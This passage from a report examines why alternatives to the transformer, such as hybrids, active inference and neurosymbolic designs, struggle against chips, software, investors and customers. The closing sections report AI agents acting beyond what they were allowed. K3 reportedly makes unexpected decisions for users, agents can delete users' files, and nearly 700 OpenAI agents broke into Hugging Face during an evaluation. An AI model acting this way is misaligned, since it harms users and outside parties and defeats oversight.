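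Advocates of combining neural networks with explicit rules say it makes a system safer because a person can trace how it reached its answer. In AlphaGeometry, a person can check the finished proof without knowing why the transformer suggested a particular point, because each step follows from a stated rule. This works well because geometry problems are given as exact symbols, whereas a self-driving car has to derive its symbols from camera images. If its neural network misses 1% of pedestrians, a rule to stop for pedestrians will fail in those cases, however readable the rule is.

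A language model can also write a program that describes how part of the world works, and people can then read and correct the program. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a promising way to build world models, but expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Systems in which a language model writes proofs and software checks them are also neurosymbolic. In all these designs, the transformer is a component, and the rules limit the damage its mistakes can do.

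### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

The London company Conjecture wants to make the whole reasoning process readable. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* proposes dividing a task into components, training language models for specific, predictable steps and using them sparingly, rather than training one very capable model and letting agents use it with few constraints. With an invoice, for example, a language model might extract the amounts, ordinary code might add them up and compare them with the contract, and a person might approve the payment.

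Conjecture describes its aim as control, which it considers an easier problem than giving an AI the right values. It wants people to know what a system can and can't do, and the system to do exactly what they tell it. This is plausible for routine work like the invoice example, where an inspector can find the step that went wrong. It is less clear how the approach would handle a step such as "decide whether this contract is risky". If a single language model performs that step, an inspector can read the diagram but not how the model reached its judgement. Splitting the step into smaller ones requires someone to know how the judgement works.

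A reader of the original proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, asked whether such a system could compete with end-to-end deep learning. Conjecture doesn't appear to have published a benchmark that answers this. Built In's undated profile, *Conjecture*, lists 17 employees and describes the company as building cognitive emulation, which is weak evidence that work continues. The design changes how developers use language models, so it doesn't replace the transformer.

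### Active inference and VERSES

VERSES, a company whose chief scientist is the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does try to do without the transformer. Its approach, active inference, comes from Friston's theory of the brain. An agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and updates it with each observation. It then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is roughly

G = −(expected preference) − (expected information gain)

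Preferences are logarithms of probabilities, so both terms have the same unit. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to one of two doors and considers each equally likely to be right. Its preference is 1 for the right door, −3 for the wrong door and 0 for reading a sign. The expected preference is therefore −1 for trying a door and 0 for reading the sign. Either action would reveal which door is right, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. G is 0.31 for trying a door and −0.69 for reading the sign, so the robot chooses the lower value and reads the sign. It seeks information without a separate rule for exploring.

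Supporters consider such agents safer because their beliefs and preferences are explicit quantities that an engineer can inspect. In the example, anyone can see that the robot gives each door a 50% chance. But an agent that learns its own variables may learn some that have no obvious meaning. Someone also has to choose the preferences, which raises the same problem as LeCun's cost function.

VERSES announced in December 2024 that its software, Genius, had solved all 100 games in a test on the code-breaking game Mastermind, and that OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 71. The result shows that a language model was the wrong tool for the task, but it shows little about active inference, because the standard game has only 1,296 possible codes and a method published by the computer scientist Donald Knuth in 1977 always finds the right one within five guesses.

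The company's 2025 work on AXIOM is a better test. AXIOM represents a scene as a set of objects and learns how they move and interact, without the gradient-based training that neural networks use. On ten simple video games, with only 10,000 steps of practice in each, it generally matched or beat DreamerV3, an established agent that learns a neural world model. VERSES' researchers designed the games, whose simple objects and plain backgrounds suit AXIOM's assumptions. The result supports the claim that an agent with an explicit model can learn quickly in a small, orderly world. No published test appears to show an active-inference system matching a transformer at general language or programming tasks.

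## Why do chips and software favour the transformer?

A new design can lose to the transformer because it is a worse idea, or because it runs badly on developers' existing chips and software. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. She thinks this has held back research by making promising ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it more expensive to try anything unusual. But concentrating on whatever runs well also brings fast progress. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of deep learning, which took off because it suited graphics chips.

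### Operations per byte

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. According to codepointer, Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers using its Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices. Nvidia lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A program therefore has to perform about 295 operations per byte to keep the Tensor Cores busy. Below that, memory bandwidth limits its speed.

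During decode, each 2-byte parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. With a single user, the chip therefore does one operation per byte it reads. If the server processes a token for each of 300 users in the same pass, it reads each parameter once and uses it 300 times, which is enough to keep the chip busy.

Each user needs a separate recurrent state, just as each needs a separate KV cache. Updating and reading one 4-byte entry of the state takes five to seven operations and moves 8 bytes, because the chip has to load the entry from memory and write it back. The chip therefore does less than one operation per byte moved, however many users it serves.

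Suppose an H100 writes one token for each of 100 users. The table uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 32-layer recurrent model from the section on state-space models, with 4-byte states:

| Data moved | Amount | Time at full bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, read once for all users | 16 GB | 4.8 ms |
| KV caches of 2,048 tokens each | 26.8 GB | 8.0 ms |
| Recurrent states, read and written | 13.4 GB | 4.0 ms |

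The arithmetic on the parameters would take only about 1.6 ms. At 1,024 tokens per user, the caches and the states would take equally long.

This traffic can slow down hybrids too. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) timed Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super with 256 requests on one B300 chip. Updating the recurrent states took longer than any other part of the model until texts reached about 100,000 tokens. The model has five recurrent layers for every attention layer, and each recurrent layer's state is as large as an attention layer's cache for 8,000 tokens. Because the chip both reads and writes the states, the two kinds of layer should move equal amounts of data at 5 × 2 × 8,000 = 80,000 tokens. Liou and colleagues say the later crossover they measured is consistent with engineers having put more work into optimising attention.

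### How FlashAttention helped the incumbent

Much of that work went into FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table of attention scores for one head has 67 million entries, or 134 MB at 2 bytes each. A simple program writes this table to memory, reads it to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights and reads them to mix the values. With 32 heads, this moves 17 GB per layer. An H100 would need about 5.1 ms to move the data but only 1.1 ms for the arithmetic.

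FlashAttention keeps the scores in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and processes the keys in blocks. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the keys, which the program doesn't know until it reaches the last block. So for each query it stores the highest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o). When a new block arrives with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, the program finds the new highest score m′ and computes

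ℓ ← e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′)
o ← e^(m − m′) o + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

After the last block, the output is o/ℓ. This matches the output of ordinary attention apart from rounding, so developers could speed up existing transformers without retraining them. Any rival architecture then had to beat the faster transformer.

Recurrent layers have no softmax, so they needed their own kernels. A recurrent layer that processes one token at a time performs operations too small to fill a Tensor Core. The H100's other arithmetic units perform only about 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, according to codepointer. Training in chunks solves this by turning most of the work into matrix multiplication, but each new update rule still needs its own fast kernel.

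Moonshot changed Kimi Delta Attention to suit the chip. Within a chunk of tokens, the method divides keys by their accumulated decay, and if a decay is close to zero, the result can be too large for bf16, a 16-bit format that holds numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Kimi K3 therefore keeps every decay above e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Over a chunk of 16 tokens, division can then enlarge a number by at most e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴, so every part of the chunk can use fast matrix multiplication.

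Moonshot's released kernels, FlashKDA, cover only the processing of prompts. Codepointer notes that the kernels for training and for generating answers remain closed, but Nvidia supplied a kernel for the latter to the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that 15 rounds of optimisation raised K3's speed for a single user from 44.3 to 112.5 tokens a second. Most of the gain came from merging small operations and from faster communication between chips, not from the recurrent update. A test of a new design with untuned software could therefore greatly underestimate the design's speed.

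### Three problems in serving a recurrent state

In October 2025, Sun explained why MiniMax had chosen full attention. He listed three remaining problems with using linear attention commercially: reusing shared prompts, storing the state at low precision and supporting speculative decoding. He thought all three could be solved, and engineers have since made progress on each.

Reusing prompts matters most for agents, which send nearly the same text at every turn. Codepointer cites a typical request with 400,000 tokens from earlier turns and 4,000 new ones. A server that has kept its earlier work needs to process only the new tokens, about 1% of the total. If the model uses a recurrent state, the server can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of that state. vLLM used to tie these points to memory blocks of several thousand tokens, so two requests could share almost their entire prompt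 without being able to reuse any of the work.

The newer design, which vLLM (2026) previewed before K3's release, sets the size of the memory block separately from the interval at which the program looks for matches. For K3, a block of 6,144 tokens contains twelve possible matching points. The program copies a saved state before extending it, so the original remains available to other requests. SGLang saves an extra state where two requests diverge, and vLLM can save one after the same beginning appears twice. Both programs could reuse prompts for K3 when Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, but vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the feature was off by default because the design was still changing.

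Low precision is harder to use when a model carries a state from token to token, because each update starts from the rounded result of the last one. Suppose an entry in the state equals 1 and should shrink by 0.1% with each token, reaching about 0.37 after 1,000 tokens. In bf16, the next number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds back to 1 and the entry never shrinks. Stochastic rounding removes this bias by rounding 0.999 down to 0.996 about a quarter of the time and up to 1 otherwise, so the average is correct.

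In *Lost in Rounding*, Weng, Chen and Liu (2026) tested the effect on six hybrids with 590 mathematics problems. With ordinary rounding to bf16, five of the models wrote answers 7% to 27% longer on average. Accuracy fell significantly in two of them. Qwen3.5-9B fell furthest, from 85.6% to 70.8%, because more of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. With a limit four times as high, it scored 86.6%, compared with 93.6% at full precision, and most of its unfinished answers were stuck in loops. Stochastic rounding restored the original 85.6% under the lower limit, at the same speed and memory use as ordinary bf16.

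Saving memory this way can even make a server slower. Weng and colleagues cite a vLLM fix for one Nemotron model, in which returning to 4-byte numbers cut the share of answers that hit the limit from 23% to 0.25%, and the server completed 2.55 times as many requests a second. *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches* (2026) reports that a different 2-byte format made the outputs of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super up to 37% longer, and that Nvidia switched to stochastic rounding.

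Even smaller formats may work if the program rounds less often. *LeapQuant* (2026) rounds the state once per group of tokens and reports that 8-bit storage matches full precision on long reasoning and programming tasks. Liou and colleagues also found no clear loss with 8 bits. With 4 bits, accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell by 13 points on average, but only by about 2 when they kept a more precise copy for updating the state.

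These fixes are only partly available to users. SGLang offers stochastic rounding for the 2-byte states of Mamba layers, but as of Weng and colleagues' November 2026 paper, it did not offer it for bf16 or Gated DeltaNet. According to codepointer, vLLM keeps K3's recurrent state in 4-byte numbers. The usual way to avoid the problem is therefore still to accept the larger state.

Speculative decoding is the most clearly solved of the three. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first error. An attention layer can drop the cache entries of rejected tokens, but a recurrent layer has already mixed those tokens into its state. In late 2025, LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* still described combining speculative decoding with efficient attention as an open problem. vLLM could combine them by saving a copy of the state after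 every guess, but with 512 requests this made a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model slower than it was without speculative decoding.

Liou and colleagues' method, ReplaySSM, stores an occasional copy of the state, S₀, and the inputs of the tokens since then. For Mamba-2, the current state is

S = γ₀S₀ + Σⱼ γⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ

where γ₀ is the product of all the decays since the copy and γⱼ the product of those after token j. To undo a guess, the program removes that token's v and k from the list. It can compute the output S q directly from the right-hand side without building S, and it writes a new S₀ only about every 16 tokens. At 512 requests, the two largest models they tested produced 1.85 and 2.10 times as many tokens a second as with vLLM's earlier method. Ordinary decoding also became 1.2 to 1.47 times as fast at 256 requests, since the chip no longer writes the state at every step.

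Most of the paper's authors work at Nvidia, but other developers have adopted the method. vLLM and SGLang support it, and Z.ai uses it to serve GLM-5.3-Flash. With speculative decoding, vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The draft model guesses tokens by block diffusion, a competitor to autoregressive generation that is now also used to speed it up.

### The cost of finding out

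Good software still doesn't tell a developer whether a new design will work at full size. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten designs at several sizes, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, for three of them. The sizes are those of the ordinary transformer, and the others are roughly comparable:

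| Design | 16 million | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million | 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Performer | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, was slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes but fell behind from the third onwards. Performer, an early linear-attention model, hardly improved as it grew. Its result is no longer evidence against linear attention, because current designs have gates and the delta rule, which Performer lacks. But rankings can still change with size, as MiniMax found with its own hybrid.

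The same experiments show why developers are cautious about changing the architecture: they could lose far more than they were likely to gain. At the largest size tested, a version with a different feed-forward layer scored 1.4 points higher than the standard transformer, while a design based on convolutions scored 17.4 points lower. By contrast, enlarging the transformer from 60 million to 2.9 billion parameters added 16.2 points.

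A convincing test of an alternative to the transformer has to be close to full size, which is expensive. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Each 8-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's comparison of Mamba-2 and transformers, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, would take about 118,000 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 million hours on the same chip. At $3 an hour, training a second model of that size for comparison would cost about $25 million.

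One such comparison may not be enough. Sun points out that a result with last month's training data could reverse with this month's. Some faults also appear only late in development, such as the numerical precision problems MiniMax encountered while training M1 with reinforcement learning.

The potential gain from changing the architecture seems real but modest. In the tests described earlier, Mamba-3 beat a matched transformer by about two points at most, and HRM-Text gained more from its training method than from its recursive design. Moonshot's efficiency figure for K3 doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of data and training methods. Sun says developers who want the same quality from less training data should look for something other than efficient attention. However, these comparisons measure quality, while the main benefit of a hybrid is that it processes long texts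 with fewer computing resources.

### How strong is the lock-in?

Specialised chips could strengthen the transformer's position. Etched, an American start-up, announced in 2024 that it was building a chip that would run only transformers. Investors valued the company at $21 billion in August 2026, according to Globes, and the infrastructure company Marlowe planned to open a data centre with Etched's chips as early as December. It is unclear whether these chips are still limited to transformers. A hybrid has the same feed-forward layers as a transformer, so those would probably suit a transformer chip, but its recurrent updates might not.

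*Beyond Moore's Law* warns that such chips could lead the industry to neglect text diffusion. Text diffusion is now a poor example of this risk, because DiffusionGemma and K3's draft model both run fast on Nvidia's general-purpose chips.

The spread of hybrids is better evidence against strong lock-in. Moonshot went from Kimi Linear to K3, which is almost 60 times as large, in nine months, and Z.ai adopted the same kind of layer a month later. But K3 had advantages that a small laboratory's design would lack. Moonshot shared the architecture with vLLM's developers before releasing the weights and contributed code for prompt reuse, and Nvidia wrote kernels for it. Much of this software now works for other hybrids, so the next developer will have less to build.

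Conversion further reduces the cost of trying a new design. A developer can keep a trained transformer's feed-forward layers and its query, key and value matrices, replace softmax attention in most layers with a recurrent update, and train the resulting model to imitate the original. The HypeNet hybrids described earlier, which came from converted transformers, could find facts in long texts, but fine-tuning on mathematics weakened this ability.

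MiniMax tried to convert a larger model to sliding windows and failed, even though, as *No Free Lunch* describes, the team varied the share of full attention, the position encoding and the way it mixed the two kinds of attention. A successful small conversion therefore can't replace a test at full size. The failure doesn't show that conversion to linear attention would also fail, because a recurrent state keeps some of the older text, which a sliding-window layer can't draw on at all.

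Chips and software therefore seem to slow the adoption of designs that rely on matrix multiplication, but not to prevent it. Pure recurrent models can use the same kernels and methods for saving states as hybrids, so their weak recall on long texts now explains their absence from the market better than poor tools do. Spiking networks are more likely to have lost a hardware lottery, because a GPU can't skip much work when a neuron stays silent.

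## Why do investors and customers mostly stay with transformers?

A company with a new design needs investors and paying customers as well as fast software. Investors have put more money into alternatives than the small number of products suggests. The table lists funding that seven organisations have announced:

| Organisation | Amount | Date | Reported valuation | Design or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
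| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | $3.5 billion before the new money | World models |
| Liquid AI | $250 million | December 2024 | $2.3 billion | Hybrids for small devices |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Early 2026 | – | Learning from much less data |
| Core Automation | $100 million | 2026 | $1 billion | New learning methods and architectures |
| Inception | $50 million | November 2025 | – | Text diffusion |
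| LawZero | About $30 million in donations | June 2025 | None (non-profit) | Scientist AI |
| Pathway | $10 million | December 2024 | – | BDH |

LeCun's AMI Labs was less than three months old when it raised $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation in 2026. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that by May the company had no product but was in early talks to raise another $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion.

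Investors used to be more cautious. In 2023, Liquid AI sought up to $100 million but raised $37.6 million, and The Information reported that some investors were wary of its unproven technology. A year later it raised $250 million. AMD's investment arm led the round, according to Liquid AI's *We raised $250M to scale capable and efficient general-purpose AI*. But TrueUp's database entry *Liquid AI* still listed that round as the company's latest in 2026.

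So companies building alternatives can raise money, but far less than the leading developers. The seven sums total about $1.65 billion. In September 2026, OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, they would spend $1.65 billion in about 20 hours. Their data centres could also run other designs, so this spending isn't all a bet on the transformer.

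About 78% of the $1.65 billion went to AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes, Inception and LawZero, which mainly want to change what a model learns or how it produces output, rather than replace transformer layers. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions and may replace gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters. Liquid AI and Pathway, which change the layers, received about 16%. The remaining 6% went to Core Automation, which wants new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

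New learning methods appeal to investors because the possible gain is large. Tworek wants models that need a hundredth of today's training data. For a model of the same size, that would also cut the computation for training to a hundredth, so the $25 million comparison run estimated in the previous section would cost $250,000. No new layer described so far would cut training computation that much. But neither company has shown that its method works.

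Investors have also backed a design for data other than text. Accelerated Understanding, a company that Anima Anandkumar of Caltech founded with Benedikt Jenik, uses neural operators, which learn how a whole physical field, such as the temperature across a chip, changes over time. NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model* reports that the founders declined an offer to join Prometheus, a company with more than $2 billion in planned capital. Prometheus later raised $12 billion, in June 2026. The report doesn't specify which architecture Prometheus uses, so the $12 billion can't be counted as investment in alternatives.

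### Why a better design may not pay

Customers usually buy a product, such as a coding assistant or a chat subscription, and most never learn what architecture its model uses. A new design therefore has to improve something they notice, which for difficult work is mainly whether the model succeeds.

Suppose one model costs $2 per programming task and fails 10% of the time, while another costs $1 and fails 15% of the time. If each failure takes $50 of an engineer's time, the average cost per task is $7 with the first model and $8.50 with the second. Over a hundred tasks, the second model saves $100, enough to cover two failures, but it fails five more times on average. A customer can therefore be better off with a slightly more capable model than with one that uses half the computation.

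Customers have paid a lot for the strongest models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of its tokens, at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million and performed about 90% as well. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, thinks customers were also paying for reliability and integration, and to avoid the trouble of switching.

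The risk of a failed training run also discourages developers. Suppose a new design would save a company $100 million in serving costs, but has a 25% chance of a fault that delays the next model by three months and loses $600 million in sales. The expected loss of $150 million exceeds the savings, so the company should keep its old design unless it can get the risk below about 17%. More tests can lower the risk, but they also cost money. The Decoder reports that Tworek left OpenAI because fundamental research of this kind was no longer a priority there.

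The inconvenience of switching suppliers makes it harder for a newcomer to win customers. According to Taboga, users would have to give up their chat history, reconnect their tools and rewrite tests tuned to one model's behaviour. This protects existing suppliers whichever architecture they use. If OpenAI replaced its architecture and kept the same interface, its customers would have little to do, but a start-up with the same new architecture would have to persuade each of them to move.

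Customers do switch models if they can save enough. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% by July 2026, although their traffic grew almost fortyfold. The open models that gained share include hybrids such as Qwen and Kimi K3, so some customers have probably moved to a new architecture without noticing.

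A company that publishes a good design may gain less from it than its competitors do. If the design cuts serving costs by 20%, a start-up that spends $10 million a year on serving saves $2 million, but a large company that spends $5 billion can read the paper and save $1 billion. Z.ai used Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention in its own model a month after K3 appeared. Google showed a diffusion model three months after Inception launched Mercury, though it may have started work on it before Mercury's launch. One of the main risks Sacra lists for Core Automation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could absorb similar ideas.

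Secrecy can prevent copying, but it weakens any claim that a design is easier to inspect, as it does for Pathway's BDH-CQ.

The stock market's reaction to K3 fits the view that a good model isn't enough to protect a company. Taboga found that between July 15 and 17, 2026, shares in Z.ai's parent company, Zhipu AI, fell by 35.1% and those in MiniMax by 17.1%. Alibaba, which also develops leading open models but has many other businesses, lost only 0.7%. Taboga doesn't attribute the falls to K3 alone, because over the same days companies reported earnings, chip stocks fell more widely, and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran.

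### A cheaper design doesn't have to mean a lower price

Linear attention reduces the memory K3 needs for long texts, but Moonshot sells the model at prices close to those of the leading American models. Taboga compares prices per million tokens, output speed and the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index:

| Model | Input | Output | Tokens per second | Cost of all tests |
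|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens, while the median model generated 63 million. At $15 per million, K3's tokens cost $1,950. Generating only 63 million would have saved about $1,000, roughly the difference between K3's and Sol's test costs. K3 was also the slowest of the six models, even though linear attention speeds up the generation of long outputs. Speed depends on a model's size and the number of chips a provider assigns to it, as well as on the kind of layers it uses.

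A seller has little reason to pass on a saving if its competitors charge more. It can keep the difference or spend it on training. According to Taboga, Moonshot also ran short of capacity after the release and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. A lower price would have made that shortage worse.

The largest recent price cut came from DeepSeek R1, a transformer with attention in every layer. Released in January 2025, it cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Taboga notes that DeepSeek reported most of its cost figures itself and that later analyses questioned them, but customers did pay the low price. Efficient engineering and a decision to undercut rivals can evidently lower prices more than a new kind of layer has so far.

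### What happened to the companies

AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a company that sold a hybrid model and gave up. It raised money at a $1.4 billion valuation in November 2023, bringing its total funding to $336 million, according to AI21 (2023). Its Jamba models combine Mamba with attention. Contrary Research's *AI21 Labs* says the company's models were known for low cost, fast output and long context windows, which are the advantages engineers expect from such a design.

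Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* (2026) reported in April that AI21 was looking for a buyer after its language models failed to penetrate the market. Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported that in May the company cut its staff from about 180 to 70. It also stopped selling models on their own because it had concluded that the revenue from them wasn't sustainable enough. It now concentrates on Maestro, a system that chooses which models and tools an AI agent should use.

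This is weak evidence against hybrids, because AI21 had many other problems. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* blames spreading its effort over too many products, high costs and a small home market. It cites industry estimates that AI21's annual revenue stayed below $50 million for several years, while Mistral and Cohere, which also sell language models to businesses, reached annual rates of about $400 million and $200 million. Both also raised much more money than AI21 after 2023. The comparison can't show whether AI21 would have done better with an ordinary transformer.

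VERSES, the active-inference company, has left AI. Its Genius software went on sale in April 2025, mainly to financial institutions. In the last quarter of that year, the company had revenue of $417,932 and a net loss of $5.48 million, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). VERSES AI (2026) announced in June that it would end its AI research and development after a review of its operations and market opportunities. Its finance chief and interim chief executive resigned within two weeks, and the company warned in July that it might be unable to continue operating.

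Liquid AI and Cartesia have survived by choosing markets where a small or fixed memory matters. Liquid AI's models run on phones, laptops, cars and satellites, according to the World Economic Forum's *Liquid AI*, a profile that reads like the company's own description. NeuronFeed's *Liquid AI review (2026)* (2026) names Mercedes-Benz and Shopify as partners, but the site earns commissions from the products it reviews. Cartesia, whose founders helped develop S4 and Mamba, sells speech generation based on state-space models. Neither company publishes revenue figures that would show how well its design sells.

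### Are niches the natural market?

Speech is a niche that can suit a recurrent model, partly because listeners notice delays immediately. Memory is another reason. If a speech model uses 50 tokens for each second of sound, an hour takes 180,000 tokens. With the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KV cache would grow to about 22 GiB, while the recurrent model of similar dimensions described earlier would still need only 32 MiB. Weak recall of distant details also matters less in speech than in a legal document, because the next fraction of a second of sound depends mostly on recent sound.

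Devices have a similar limit. A phone has little memory and usually serves one person, so it can't read the parameters once for several users, as a data centre can. A customer may also accept a less capable model that offers privacy or works without a network connection. Liquid AI's models still have attention layers, though, so this niche is evidence for small hybrids rather than for designs without attention.

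Companies market diffusion models on their speed, for uses such as the telephone agents and coding tools described earlier. The Decoder's *Inception raises $50 million to bring fast, affordable diffusion models* contrasted the 1,000 tokens a second claimed for Inception's Mercury with 40 to 60 for models like GPT-5. Accelerated Understanding is pursuing other uses, such as chip design and weather prediction. It says its model accepted 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt, but these are physical measurements, so the figure isn't comparable with a language model's context window.

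These niche markets are a sensible place for a start-up to begin because customers can measure the advantage directly, and the strongest general model often isn't the best choice. But the largest alternative designs by number of parameters, K3 and the Qwen hybrids, compete in the general market. So the designs furthest from the transformer sell in niches, while designs that keep some full or sparse attention can sell in any market.

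### Do alternatives simply perform worse?

A simpler explanation is that customers reject most alternatives because the models aren't as good. As earlier sections described, Mamba-2 failed at phone-book lookups, DiffusionGemma lost accuracy in mathematics, and V-JEPA 2-AC had trouble grasping boxes. Such weaknesses are enough to explain why these systems haven't replaced ChatGPT, without any theory about investors or switching costs.

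K3's success also supports this explanation. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index at its release, which Taboga says put it third overall, and demand then exceeded Moonshot's capacity. Customers accepted its unusual architecture once it performed well. If they strongly objected to anything other than a transformer, K3 should have struggled.

K3 may have succeeded for reasons other than its linear attention. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers, and attributed about 3.4 million queries to Moonshot. Taboga writes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and the dispute remains unresolved. Training on a rival's answers could improve a model whatever its architecture.

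Performance also depends partly on money. A design with little funding gets smaller models, less training data and fewer engineers, so it looks worse than the transformer when finished products are compared. Tests that match models on size and training data remove most of this effect, and in them pure recurrent models still had trouble with recall, while the best newer designs equalled or slightly beat the transformer on short texts. Poor performance therefore explains the absence of pure recurrent language models well, but it explains less about Scientist AI, which has no finished model for customers to reject.

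### Why is safety hard to sell?

A safer system can be worth much more to society than to the company that buys it. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $1 billion. The expected damage is $10,000 a year. If the buyer pays for 5% of the damage and others bear the rest, a design that halves the risk is worth $5,000 a year in total but only $250 a year to the buyer. A buyer that considers only its own costs won't pay an extra $1,000 a year for it.

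Buyers can measure a system's speed in an afternoon, but they also have trouble checking whether it is safer. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, they would need to see it complete about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones it will be used for later. If customers can't tell a safe design from one that is only advertised as safe, they won't pay more for either, and the developer who spent money on safety won't recover it.

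AI21's history suggests that even reliability, which benefits the buyer directly, can be hard to sell. The company targeted industries that needed dependable systems that invented fewer answers. According to Calcalist, critics thought its chairman was trying to educate the market instead of adapting to it.

Lanyon AI, a start-up in Princeton, has chosen customers for whom both problems are smaller. It sells to industries such as aerospace and nuclear energy, where the buyer would bear much of the loss from a failure. A language model writes a formal specification, and symbolic methods turn it into code, along with a proof that the code matches the specification. The company raised $10.6 million in August and claims that its output is correct by construction (Lanyon AI, 2026). The code can still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong, a limitation shared by other proofs of this kind.

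Most large customers currently want an agent that completes work. Taboga observes that American laboratories increasingly sell systems such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which run a model repeatedly and connect it to tools. According to Taboga, these systems have higher margins than the models themselves. AI21 also moved toward such systems when it dropped Jamba. The demand for agents is a disadvantage for Scientist AI, since a customer who wants a program repaired gets less from a system that only estimates probabilities. LawZero's plan to use its Predictor as a guardrail fits this demand better, because a company could buy the guardrail and keep its agent.

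Users of agents also have reasons to want more control. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 can be too proactive when a request is ambiguous and may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Customers bear the damage when an agent deletes their files, so they have a motive to pay for prevention. They are therefore likely to pay for protection against such mistakes sooner than for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly affect other people.

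### Did the incidents of 2026 change the incentives?

The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

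Investors' interest doesn't seem to have fallen. In September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March, before the attack. Investors may have considered the risk and decided that growing revenue outweighed it. But money did not visibly move from conventional laboratories to safer designs. The companies responded with pauses, stronger containment and promises to admit outside evaluators, none of which changes the architecture.

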